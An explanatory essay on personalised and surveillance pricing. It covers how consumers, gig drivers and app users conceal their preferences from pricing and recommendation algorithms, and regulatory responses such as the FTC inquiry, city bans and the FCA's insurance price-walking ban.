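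The inquiry also covers what the ride and delivery companies pay their workers. Ferguson said people deserve to know whether companies use personal data to work out the lowest pay a worker will accept (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Workers can lose bargaining power in the same way buyers do, except that here the company is the one paying. A driver who would take a trip for $8 gains $4 if the app offers everyone $12, but only 10 cents if the company uses the offers she accepted before to predict that she will take $8.10.

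## Concealing what one would pay

The driver could protect herself by turning down some trips she would be glad to take. If she refuses everything under $11 this month, the app may predict that she won't drive for less, so she gives up income now to get better offers later. Economists use the term *ratchet effect* for people holding back because someone will use their current behaviour to set worse terms later. The name comes from planned economies, where factory managers avoided beating a production target because the planners would then raise it. A shopper who leaves a full basket in the hope of a discount code does something similar.

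### A shop that remembers

Suppose a shop sells the same product in two periods. Half its customers would pay up to $10 each time and half up to $4, as in the earlier example with six buyers. The product costs nothing to make, and everyone cares as much about the second period as the first. The shop knows this split but not which group each customer belongs to.

If customers don't realise that the shop keeps records, it charges $10 in the first period. Half of them buy, which brings in $5 per customer. The shop now knows who has the higher limit, so in the second period it charges those people $10 and everyone else $4. That earns another $5 plus $2, for a total of $12 per customer.

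Now suppose the shop promises to ignore past purchases, and customers believe it. A price of $10 earns an average of $5 per customer in each period, and a price of $4 earns $4. The shop therefore charges $10 in both periods and earns an average of $10 per customer over the two periods.

The shop does worst if it tracks purchases and customers foresee it. A high buyer who pays $10 in the first period reveals her limit and gets no surplus in either period. If she refuses, she looks like a low buyer, pays $4 in the second period and keeps $6. She will therefore buy in the first period only if the price is $4 or less, which leaves her at least $6. At $4 everyone buys, so the shop earns $4 but doesn't learn who would have paid more. In the second period it charges everyone $10 and earns $5, for a total of $9.

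| | First-period price | Second-period price | Shop earns per customer | Average surplus per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tracks, customers unaware | $10 | $10 for those who bought, $4 for the rest | $12 | $0 |
| Shop promises to ignore history | $10 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Shop tracks, customers foresee it | $4 | $10 | $9 | $3 |

Charging aware customers nearly $10 at the start would be worse still. Two thirds of the high buyers would refuse. If more did, so many refusers would be high buyers that the shop would charge refusers $10 too, and refusing would gain them nothing. Only one customer in six would buy in the first period, and the shop would earn less than $6.70 overall.

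The promise is worth $1 per customer to the shop because high buyers can copy low ones. Selling to low buyers in one period brings in an extra $2 per customer on average, but the shop must then let each high buyer keep $6, which costs it an average of $3 per customer. Acquisti and Varian (2001), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, show that a monopolist that can commit to its prices never gains by basing them on past purchases, provided customers plan ahead and their limits stay the same. They also consider sellers that offer returning customers better service, which gives people a reason to let a shop recognise them.

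Tracking becomes profitable again if customers are impatient. Let *d* be the weight they give to the second period, where 1 means they care about it as much as the first. Refusing is worth only 6*d* dollars to a high buyer, so she will pay up to 10 − 6*d* dollars at the start. The shop earns half of that, plus $7 in the second period, or 12 − 3*d* dollars. This exceeds the $10 from a promise when *d* is below two thirds. A customer who expects never to return has a *d* of zero, so she has no reason to conceal what she would pay.

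### Selling the customer list

*Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* (Taylor, 2004) studies two firms, one of which can sell its purchase records to the other. What a customer would pay the first firm only partly predicts what she would pay the second. If customers don't foresee the sale of the records, the first firm may charge a high price partly to find out who will pay it. If they do foresee it, some customers who value both products highly refuse the high price to hide what they would pay. Enough of them refuse to make the records worthless, and the first firm would do better with a binding promise not to sell them.

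Such promises are hard to keep. Taylor describes the online shop Toysmart, which had told customers it would never share their information. When it went bankrupt in June 2000, its creditors regarded the customer list as one of its most valuable assets, and only a legal challenge by the FTC stopped the sale. A firm that sells customers one product after another may find it practically impossible to promise not to look at its own records. In September 2000, Amazon charged customers prices for DVDs that differed by up to 40 per cent, based on their purchase histories. After privacy groups objected, it apologised and refunded 6,896 people.

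Customers don't always benefit from a promise of privacy either. In the example, aware customers get an average surplus of $3 from a shop that tracks them and nothing from one that doesn't, because the tracking shop lowers its first price to $4 to avoid refusals. Taylor finds the same pattern for some mixes of customers. But when most people have high limits, the first firm keeps its price high and accepts the refusals. A promise of privacy then prevents those lost sales without making customers worse off.

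### Scores that customers can't see

A shop can also learn about customers from data companies, which sell scores such as a person's estimated "customer lifetime value". *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2019) models a customer who buys from a series of firms. Each firm sees a score based on imperfect records of her past purchases and uses it to set her price. She chooses how much to buy as well as whether to buy.

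If a consumer doesn't know that firms use her past purchases to score how much she would pay, better data just make her pay more. Once she knows, she buys less at any given price to keep her score down, and the firm she is buying from has to lower its price. Someone who buys a lot may save more from the lower price than she loses by buying less and by paying personalised prices later.

Whether the customer gains depends heavily on whether she can see her own score. The two economists explain why in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), a post on the Federal Reserve blog Liberty Street Economics. Suppose a shop quotes her a surprisingly high price. If she can see that her score is ordinary, she knows the price is too high for her score and can skip the purchase. If her score is hidden, she takes the high price as a sign that her score is high and that other firms will keep charging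 her more, since scores change slowly. She then expects to buy little in future, so a lower score would save her little, and she has less reason to hold back now. Because customers react less to high prices when their scores are hidden, firms can charge them more.

Bonatti and Cisternas find that a customer who knows about hidden scores can end up worse off than one who doesn't. They also find that firms do better with scores that give old purchases too much weight, because prices then react less to what a customer buys today and she has less reason to disguise it. They deliberately leave out any useful service that firms might provide with the data, so their model can't show whether scoring is harmful overall.

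### Guessing which answers lower the price

These theories assume that people know which behaviour reveals what they would pay. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2024) tested this in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, using a lottery ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning £5. They first collected 804 responses from Americans, who answered ten questions about risk, rated ten kinds of film and indicated the most they would pay for the ticket. The risk questions covered topics such as smoking, insurance and what the person would do if an investment lost 14 per cent of its value. This group had no reason to distort their answers, because the answers didn't affect what they paid.

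The researchers then built two pricing models, one from the risk answers and one from the film ratings. Each model priced the ticket at £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09, depending on the predicted limit. Neither was very accurate. The risk answers explained 13.8 per cent of the variation in people's limits, and the film ratings 11.4 per cent. Film tastes predict what people will pay for a gamble partly because both are related to personality and gender.

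About 300 new people took each survey, knowing that a statistical model would use their answers to set their price. Before seeing the price, they could pay 10p to hide their answers and get an anonymous price instead. The anonymous price was £1.85, the most profitable single price for the original group, though participants didn't know that when they chose.

| | Risk survey | Film survey |
|---|---|---|
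| Questions with signs of altered answers | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Effect on the average predicted limit | About 9p lower | No clear effect |
| Average personalised price | £1.93 | £2.01 |
| Share who paid to hide their answers | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Of those who didn't pay, share who were right not to | 67% | 24% |

People who took the risk survey tended to present themselves as cautious, for instance by saying they would sell the falling investment. They also claimed to expect faster income growth, which was associated with a higher limit in the original data, but the final model did not use that question. In the film survey, people most clearly changed their answers by rating horror films higher. If they meant to look unwilling to pay, this was a poor choice, because horror fans in the original group would pay slightly more for the ticket.

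Simply hearing that a lottery was coming might have changed people's answers. To check this, Bó and colleagues gave the surveys to two more groups and told them the price was already fixed. Compared with these groups, people who thought their answers could affect the price still answered four of the risk questions differently, but none of the film questions.

The people who took the film survey bought less privacy, although they needed it more. Of those who left their answers visible, 76 per cent faced the top price of £2.09, though hiding them would have cut the total cost of a ticket to £1.95. Bó and colleagues think people most likely assumed that film ratings wouldn't affect the price. Participants may also have been overconfident that they could fool the model, or have wanted to hide the risk answers, which felt more personal. A shop that sees few customers choosing privacy therefore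 can't conclude that they don't value it.

Even the successful gaming, in the risk survey, left the average personalised price above the £1.85 that anyone could get by hiding. But the stakes were small, and people had only one try. With practice they might have learned which answers lowered their price, although customers of a real shop would seldom find out what price a different answer would have brought.

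Explaining an algorithm to people may not help them hide information from it. Bó and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jeanne Hagenbach and Aurélien Salas in which people answered six questions about themselves and could then hide some of the answers from an algorithm. They were trying to stop it from guessing their answer to one target question. Participants often hid the wrong answers and left related ones visible, which the algorithm could use to work out the target answer. They made worse choices when they were told how the algorithm worked.

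Successful concealment can also have a drawback. In another experiment that Bó and colleagues cite, by Adrian Hillenbrand and Svenja Hippel, shoppers knew that their searches could reveal what they wanted and raise the price. Some accepted products that suited them less well for a chance to pay less.

Sales records rarely show how often real customers conceal what they would pay. A customer who refuses a high price to protect her future prices looks the same in the records as one who can't afford it. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know whether each customer was aware of personalised pricing and which of her actions were meant to influence it.

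### What silence reveals

Hiding was safe in the lottery experiment because the researchers had fixed the anonymous price in advance. A real shop could adjust it after seeing who hides. Among participants who faced the same price of £1.85, those who had paid for privacy were about 11 percentage points more likely to buy the ticket. They may have been willing to pay more, or they may have felt safer with a price that didn't depend on their answers. Either way, a shop that noticed the pattern would have a reason to raise the anonymous price.

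One customer's decision to share data can also raise the price for others, an effect economists call a *privacy externality*. Suppose 30 of a shop's 100 customers would pay up to $10 and the other 70 would pay up to $4. With no data, the shop charges everyone $4 and earns $400, because a price of $10 would bring in only $300. It then offers 10 cents off to anyone who shares records proving that they would pay at most $4.

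Once 26 low buyers have accepted, 74 customers remain silent, and 30 of them have high limits. The shop can now earn $300 from the silent group by charging $10 but only $296 by charging $4, so it raises their price to $10. The other 44 low buyers can't afford that and have to share their records too. All 70 low buyers save 10 cents each, and the 30 customers with high limits, who shared nothing, each pay $6 more.

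The result would differ if the shop had charged everyone $10 from the start. Low buyers who proved their limit would get a product they had been going without, and high buyers would pay the same as before.

Hiding can hurt other customers too. If the shop in the two-period example recognises people only from their purchase records, which they can delete for free, each high buyer has a reason to delete hers. If they all do, nobody needs to refuse a purchase to stay anonymous, so the shop can charge $10 in both periods. Customers then lose the $3 average surplus they had when it tracked them. Bó and colleagues cite another theoretical paper, in which Rhodes and Zhou also find that people's privacy choices can affect one another in ways that reduce consumers' welfare overall.

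### Software that shops for the buyer

AI shopping agents, which search and buy on a customer's behalf, could do some of this work. An agent could check an item's price from several locations, with and without the customer's account, and buy at the lowest price. In 2025 a reporter for a San Francisco news outlet changed a browser's location by hand and found that customers in Phoenix and the Midwest paid less than San Franciscans for the same New York hotel rooms (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*).

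Few people would do that for every purchase. The retail analyst Neil Saunders explains in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that online shoppers can't see the prices on other people's screens, and supermarket shoppers can't remember every shelf price. An agent could record both and consistently refuse high prices. If every customer of the two-period shop had an agent that foresaw the tracking, the shop's earnings would fall from $12 to $9 per customer.

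But an agent is most useful when it has access to the customer's limit, which the shop wants to find out. If the company behind the agent also earns money from sellers, the customer has to rely on the same kind of promise that Toysmart's customers did. Shops may also learn how an agent bargains. If a shop learns that a popular agent always accepts the third offer, it will save its best price until then, and may make that price no better than it has to be. A shop that can identify agents may also charge their users a different price. Agents are therefore likely to protect customers best when the companies behind them earn nothing from sellers and shops can't tell the agents from ordinary visitors.

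### Disclosure rules

In August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy under which businesses should disclose more about personalised pricing than New York State already requires. Where customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same, a business should say that the price is personalised, what the personalisation is based on and which types of data it uses. Omitting this information would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice. The agency has no power to ban personalised pricing outright.

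The FTC reasons that customers who know about a personalised price can avoid it by browsing privately, disguising their location, choosing another shop or not buying. The lottery experiment only partly supports this. Participants knew that a model would set the price, knew what data it would use and could hide the data for 10p. Most people who took the risk survey hid their data, but most of those who took the film survey did not. A notice about personalised pricing will probably help most when the data are obviously connected to the product. Bonatti and Cisternas's results suggest that a notice could even do harm if customers learn that a score exists but can't see the score.

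A simpler notice might work better. If a shop had to show each customer both her personalised price and the price she would get without her data, she could choose between them without understanding the model. Lottery participants saw both prices only at the end. But a shop could raise the anonymous price until nearly every personalised price looked like a discount.

Disclosure also helps more when customers can change the relevant data. In one of the FTC's examples, a ride company charges more to customers who don't have a rival's app on their phones. A customer who learns this can install one in a minute. In another, a hotel charges a guest more because it infers from its data that she is travelling to a funeral. She can't change the reason for her trip, so disclosure helps her only if she can book somewhere else or keep the hotel from finding out.

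### The case for and against bans

Some states and cities have banned surveillance pricing rather than rely on customers to protect themselves. Smalley reports that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have bans, and that Seattle's became law in October 2026. New York City's council passed a ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November. The bill would cover online and in-store prices, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote but had not signed the bill by 17 November. New York State's legislature passed a similar bill in June, which Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed by mid-November.

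The strongest argument for a ban is that it protects people who don't know which of their data affect the price. The council cited a whistleblower from a large ride company, who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low because they might have no other way home. A passenger is unlikely to guess that her battery affects the fare, and can't easily recharge it on the street.

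*Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026) reports that companies including Uber argued against the city's ban. The economic case against bans is that some people now pay less because of their data. Many of ZipRecruiter's smaller customers, for example, would have paid less under personalised prices than under the best single price. A ban has the same effect as a promise to ignore purchase history, so the two-period shop shows when a ban helps. The table gives customers' average surplus over both periods, for the original mix of customers and for one in which only 30 per cent have the $10 limit.

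| | Tracking, customers unaware | Tracking, customers foresee it | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have the $10 limit | $0 | $3 | $0 |
| 30 per cent have the $10 limit | $0 | $3.60 | $3.60 |

With the original mix of customers, a ban on tracking helps no customer and hurts those who would have foreseen the tracking. It also raises the shop's earnings from these aware customers from $9 to $10, because they can trust a ban but couldn't trust the shop's own promise not to track them. With fewer high buyers, a shop that can't track charges $4 in both periods. A shop that can track has a reason to start at $10 to find out who will pay it, so a ban saves unaware customers $3.60 on average. Aware customers get the same surplus either way, because they would refuse the $10 price.

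The case for a ban is therefore stronger where customers are unaware and a shop without data would choose a low price. The experiments suggest that many customers are unaware in the relevant sense, since even people who know about the pricing model may not know which data affect it. The FTC interprets the limited research to mean that some customers gain while others lose, and that customers become less likely to benefit as personalised pricing grows more sophisticated.

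Opponents can also argue that lawmakers are banning something they know little about. Saunders doesn't think the practice is widespread among mainstream retailers, and many of the accused companies deny using it. If Saunders and these companies are right, a ban would cost the companies little, but it wouldn't save customers much either.

New York City's bill exempts genuine discounts, including loyalty programmes and reductions for students and veterans, to keep the benefits of lower prices. A student discount lowers the price for many people who are unwilling or unable to pay much, without predicting anything about each person. But personal coupons can amount to personalised prices, so the city would have to decide which of a loyalty programme's coupons were genuine discounts. It would probably need to see how the shop chose them, because each customer can see only her own.

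## Predicting reactions: policyholders, drivers and rival sellers

A car owner might pay up to £1,000 a year for insurance rather than give up driving, but her insurer can't charge her that much if she will switch to a rival that sells the same cover for £330. To set her renewal price, the insurer needs to predict whether she will leave. Companies also predict whether workers will accept an offer and whether rival sellers will follow a price rise. People who value a thing equally can react very differently to the same offer.

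Suppose an insurer has two groups of 100 customers, and each customer costs £300 to insure. If it charges £330 for renewal, 90 people in each group stay, and it makes £2,700 from each. If it charges £400, 80 people stay in the first group but only 20 in the second, and it makes £8,000 from the first and £2,000 from the second. It therefore raises the price only for the first group, even if both groups value insurance the same.

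### Customers who are likely to stay

Many British insurers set prices this way until 2022. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), investigated home and motor insurance and published interim findings in *General insurance pricing practices* (2019). Most of the insurers it studied used one model to predict a customer's claims and others to predict her behaviour. A conversion model estimated how likely she was to buy at each price, and a retention model estimated how likely she was to renew. Insurers updated these models by making small price changes and watching who left.

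The pricing models used anywhere from fewer than 50 to more than 400 facts about each customer. Some were obviously connected to risk, such as whether a house had a smoke detector. Others included where the customer shopped, which browser they used and whether their policy renewed automatically.

Insurers often offered new customers a low price, sometimes below cost, and then raised it at each renewal, with the largest increases for people unlikely to switch. This practice is known as *price walking*. The FCA found that, for a typical level of risk, new customers paid an average of £285 for motor insurance, while those who had stayed for more than five years paid £370. Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and would have saved a total of £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk. About a third of the people surveyed who paid high prices had at least one sign of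 vulnerability, such as little money to fall back on.

Customers could avoid the increases by switching or haggling every year, and many did. But their effort didn't make insurance any cheaper to provide. The FCA estimated that insurers spent £2.3 billion a year attracting new business, which all customers ultimately paid for.

### What the ban changed

In January 2022 the FCA banned price walking in home and motor insurance. Insurers may not charge renewing customers more than they would charge them as new customers, and must make automatic renewal easy to cancel. FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) evaluated the results in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, using data on about a tenth of the customers of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers. The table shows average prices, not adjusted for inflation or risk.

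| | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers fell from £95.38 to £49.17. Nearly all of the fall came from higher prices for new customers, although existing customers benefited from paying about the same during a period of high inflation.

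In motor insurance, new customers already paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the ban, and the difference grew to £109.19 after it. The FCA counts this as a success because drivers who stay with an insurer are much cheaper to insure on average. Before the ban, insurers charged these drivers almost as much as new customers and made larger profits from them.

The remaining gap in home insurance doesn't prove that insurers are breaking the rules. Someone who chooses an expensive policy because she likes the brand is probably less likely to shop around later. Policies with high profit margins therefore end up with more long-standing customers, even if the insurer never considers how long they have stayed. When FCA supervisors investigated suspicious patterns, they mostly found explanations of this kind or technical errors.

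Repair costs rose sharply at about the same time as the ban, so its effect can't be isolated from average prices alone. The ban also applied to every insurer, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Chan and colleagues instead compared policies by how steeply insurers had raised their margins on loyal customers before 2022. If the ban lowered average prices, it should have lowered them most where price walking had been steepest.

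They found this pattern in motor insurance, where they estimate the ban reduced the average price by £6.63 per policy (range £0.68 to £12.59). Across 27.9 million policies, that saves drivers about £185 million a year. The central estimate of savings over ten years is £1.6 billion (range £163 million to £3.0 billion).

The FCA had forecast savings of £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion in motor insurance. (The total was £3.7 billion until the regulator found an error in its code, according to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study*.) The central estimate for motor insurance is about two thirds of the FCA's forecast for it. Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices, but the effect may have been too small for them to detect, and their method would miss any change that affected all insurers equally.

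Long-standing customers gained from the ban, while new customers lost the cheapest introductory deals. The £6.63 saving is an average across both groups. Chan and colleagues had data on policies but not on people's incomes, so they couldn't tell whether the customers who gained or lost were rich or poor. The winners may include vulnerable people who struggled to shop around, but also wealthy people who hadn't bothered. Some of the losers may be poor people who used to save by switching every year.

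Switching changed slightly, in the direction the FCA expected. Chan and colleagues measured it by the share of policies that customers didn't renew the following year, which also counts people who gave up insurance altogether. Between 2020 and 2022, this share fell from 26 to 25 per cent in home insurance and rose from 39 to 40 per cent in motor insurance. In both markets, leaving had become easier and recent customers did it more often, but long-standing customers had less reason to leave and did so less often.

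### New products for new customers

The ban gave insurers a reason to launch new policies. Suppose 100,000 customers each pay an insurer £400 a year for a policy, and the insurer needs to charge £350 to attract new ones. Cutting the price of that policy to £350 would lose it £5 million a year from existing customers. It can instead launch a slightly different policy at £350 to compete for new customers, and keep charging existing customers £400.

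*Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in 8 million motor insurance enquiries on the price comparison site Compare the Market. After the ban, the third of insurers with the most existing customers offered 50 per cent more products, while the others offered about as many as before. Customers who didn't switch products still paid 40 per cent more than the cheapest price available to them.

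This is consistent with the FCA's finding that price walking declined. The 40 per cent figure comes from comparing what a customer pays with the best offer from any insurer, and some of that gap would exist without price walking, because the cheapest insurer can change from year to year. But a customer who stops shopping around still risks overpaying, even though her own insurer has to treat her like a new customer.

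Coen and colleagues also have some evidence about who lost the introductory deals. People were more likely to stay with their insurer after buying if they were young, had cheap cars or were out of work because of sickness or disability. In the run-up to the ban, new policies became more expensive for these groups relative to people who were likely to keep searching. Insurers had offered these groups low prices at first because they expected to raise those prices later.

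### Drivers who are likely to accept

A ride-hailing app offers a driver a trip, which she must accept or decline. Uber's drivers in Britain used to earn a fixed share of a fare that depended on time and distance. In early 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on patterns in drivers' behaviour.

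In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the effects using 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. The drivers had obtained their records from Uber under data protection law, with help from the non-profit Worker Info Exchange. The table compares their hourly pay in the years before and after dynamic pricing, adjusted for inflation but not for costs such as fuel.

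| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or with a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits, not from lower pay while working. Drivers in the study blamed an influx of new drivers, which costs Uber little because it doesn't pay drivers for time spent waiting. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

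Uber used to take a fixed 25 per cent of the fare. Under dynamic pricing, its share exceeded 50 per cent on some trips, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber had already responded to press reports of shares as high as 47 per cent, saying that these were not typical over a week and that its share had "remained stable for many years". Binns and colleagues agree that the average across trips is still 25 per cent, although the median rose to 29 per cent.

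But Uber can take more money without raising its average percentage per trip. Suppose a driver has one £10 trip and one £40 trip. If Uber takes 25 per cent of each, it gets £12.50. If it takes 10 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second, the average is still 25 per cent, but Uber gets £17. Binns and colleagues found that Uber does take a larger share of higher fares. For each hour a driver spent on a trip, Uber kept £8.47 after paying the driver in the period before March 2022, and £11.70 in the period after dynamic pricing was introduced. Uber calculates its share differently, by first subtracting passenger discounts and fees that it passes on.

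None of this shows that Uber pays individual drivers the least they will accept. A model that Binns and colleagues trained on trips from 2023 explained 89 per cent of the variation in pay in 2024 from distance, duration, time of day and similar facts. Pay could therefore differ only to a limited extent between drivers on similar trips, though even a small difference adds up over thousands of trips. A model trained on 2022 trips could not usefully predict pay in 2023, so experienced drivers had to relearn which trips paid well. The drivers were volunteers who may have been unhappier with Uber than most, and demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed during the study. Binns and colleagues therefore don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay.

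### Declining the cheap orders

A platform has no reason to offer more to a driver who always accepts. In 2019, two drivers for DoorDash, the largest American food delivery company, started #DeclineNow, a campaign asking drivers to refuse any order paying less than $7. They believed that after each refusal DoorDash offered the order to another driver for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents. Refusing an order could therefore raise another driver's pay, but the driver who refused might get nothing.

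*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign. One order arrives each minute and takes half an hour to deliver. Its pay starts at $4. The platform offers it to a randomly chosen available driver and adds 25 cents after each refusal, so the pay reaches $7 after 12 refusals. Driving costs $3.60 per order, so the driver makes a profit of 40 cents at $4 and $3.40 at $7.

The results depend on how many drivers are working. With 30 or fewer, a driver who finishes a delivery is the only one available for the next order, so she can keep refusing it until the pay reaches $7 without losing it to another driver. Drivers in the campaign then make $6.80 an hour after costs, compared with 80 cents for those who accept every order.

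With more than 30 drivers, someone outside the campaign may take the order first. If half the available drivers belong to the campaign, a member gets the order only if the platform picks members 13 times in a row, a 1 in 8,192 chance. If nine tenths belong, the chance is about 1 in 4. Drivers outside the campaign benefit from any refusals that come before their turn, so they can earn more than members without refusing anything.

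Sigg and colleagues prove that the campaign always raises the average income of all drivers in the model. But an individual driver earns more by joining only if there are few spare drivers or most drivers have joined. The researchers suggest that members work in shifts to reduce the number of drivers available at any time. Shifts help large groups most, because they also leave fewer members on the road to refuse orders.

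The little real evidence is encouraging but weak. In a test by drivers in a Facebook group, those who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before costs, while those who declined low-paying orders earned $21.15. This comparison can't show whether refusals raised the offers or selective drivers simply waited for better orders. Sigg and colleagues also cite a report by the founder of Worker Info Exchange that Deliveroo raised its offer for one delivery from £6.04 to £9.20 over 90 minutes of refusals. An interviewee in Marketplace's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay* thinks the campaign can work, especially in very small areas. That fits the model, in which a smaller group can succeed when fewer drivers compete for each order.

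The model also assumes that the platform never punishes drivers for refusing. Some Uber drivers who spoke to Binns and colleagues suspected that the app ignored them after they turned down a few trips. Drivers whose pay held up after dynamic pricing began had accepted a slightly larger share of their offers than other drivers did. The platform may have rewarded them for accepting, or they may have accepted more because they got better offers.

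### Rivals who are likely to follow

A shop that wants to raise its prices needs to know what other shops will do. Suppose it sells 100 units a day of a product for $20 each. Each unit costs it $15, so it makes a daily profit of $500. It considers charging $22. If its main rival does the same, it will sell 95 units and make $665. If the rival stays at $20, it will sell only 40 and make $280. The increase is worth trying if the chance that the rival will follow is above 57 per cent. A shop with thousands of products could predict this chance for each product and raise only the prices that rivals are likely to match.

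The FTC accuses Amazon of doing this with an algorithm called Project Nessie. According to Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*, the FTC says the algorithm identified products for which other online stores would follow Amazon's price increases, and that it cost American households more than $1 billion. Amazon asked the court to dismiss the whole suit, which includes the Nessie claim. It argued that the FTC had mistaken common retail practices for anticompetitive conduct and had not identified harm to consumers.

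The allegation has not yet gone to trial. The FTC and a group of state attorneys general are due to face Amazon in court on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*. Law360 reports that New Jersey and Pennsylvania lost their state-law claims over the project in March 2025.

A rival is easiest to predict when it sets prices with software that follows a fixed rule. Suppose two shops, A and B, sell similar products that cost them nothing. Each shop's daily sales equal 120 minus twice its own price plus the other shop's price. The table shows the prices that result when A knows how B will respond.

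| How B sets its price | A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as A | $40.00 | $40.00 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| After seeing A's price, to earn the most it can | $42.86 | $40.71 | $3,214 | $3,315 |
| Always $1 below A | $59.50 | $58.50 | $3,540 | $3,656 |
| Always the same as A | $60.00 | $60.00 | $3,600 | $3,600 |

In the second row, B responds quickly but has no fixed rule. A knows that B will raise its price somewhat if A does, so A loses fewer customers by charging more than it would if B kept its price the same. Both shops earn more than they did when they set prices at the same time, and customers pay more.

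The third row is more surprising, because B's rule of always undercutting A leads to higher prices. Once A has tested the rule by changing its own price a few times, it knows that B will follow any increase. A can then raise both prices to almost $60 without contacting B. Competition law generally forbids shops to agree on prices, but it is harder to apply when one shop has only worked out how the other's software behaves.

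### When it helps to be predictable

Shop B benefits from being predictable because its price-matching rule discourages A from cutting prices. When both shops charge $60, A earns $3,600. Cutting its price to $50 would raise that to $4,000 if B didn't react, but lower it to $3,500 if B matched the cut at once. A promise to match any price can therefore keep prices high.

The rule works only if A believes that B will stick to it. When A charges $60, B could earn $4,050 by charging $45, so B has a reason to break the rule. If A expects B to do that, the result is the one in the second row of the table. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can gain in a negotiation by giving up their freedom to change their minds. Software that matches prices automatically can commit B to the rule in this way, as long as nobody at B overrides it.

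A predictable refusal can help a driver for the same reason. If a platform has only one driver nearby and knows that she never accepts less than $7, it has no reason to offer her less. But if another driver will take $4, the same prediction may lead the platform to stop sending her orders. Her refusal gives her bargaining power only when she is hard to replace, which is why #DeclineNow needed so many drivers to join.

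An insurance customer can put pressure on her insurer without other customers joining her, because an insurer that loses her also loses the profit on her policy. She would do best if the insurer's retention model predicted that she would leave over a small price increase. The FCA's 2019 report mentions services that use AI to find a better deal and switch the customer automatically. A customer who used one would be entirely predictable, but her insurer could keep her only by offering a competitive price.

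## Recommender systems: users, creators and groups who shape what the model learns

Someone who uses a music app usually gains from accurate prediction, because she wants to hear songs she likes and the company wants her to keep listening. A loan applicant with a weak record, in contrast, may hope the lender predicts wrongly. But the music app learns from everything the listener plays, including nursery rhymes she put on for a friend's child and a guilty pleasure she wants to hear once a month, so she also wants to choose what it learns from.

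### Naive and strategic users

Designers of recommender systems usually assume that a person's reaction to a song depends only on the song. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call someone who behaves this way *naive*. She does whatever she enjoys most at the moment. A *strategic* user also considers what the app will learn from her reaction, and may give up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later. If *Z*ₜ is the item the app recommends at step *t*, *B*ₜ is her response and *U* is her enjoyment, the naive user maximises *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ) at each step. The strategic user maximises the expected total over all *T* steps,

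E[ *U*(*Z*₁, *B*₁) + … + *U*(*Z*_T, *B*_T) ],

given what she believes about the algorithm.

Suppose an app shows a user a cat video that she would value at 3. She believes that if she watches it, the next ten videos will all be about cats, worth 1 each to her, and that if she skips it, they will be a mixture worth 2 each. She expects a total of 13 from watching and 20 from skipping, so a strategic user skips a video she would have enjoyed. If she believes that the app learns only from likes, she will watch the video without pressing like and expect a total of 23.

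Researchers disagree about how often users act strategically. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) holds that most users simply pick the option they prefer, but suggests that they might act strategically if they thought the system was promoting content regardless of their interests.

### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues tested for strategic behaviour with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player chose songs at random whatever the listener did, so any differences between groups came from what the researchers had told them.

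Half the participants expected to receive personalised recommendations at the end. The researchers told the other half that they wanted to learn what people in general like. Before the second session, some participants in each half learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest learned nothing about how it worked.

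Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought listening time did. That is about 1.8 times as many, though the figure in the paper's abstract is 1.9. Those with no information were roughly halfway between. Expecting recommendations also led people to use 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip three more songs within five seconds, and spend about a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to show the algorithm more of their tastes.

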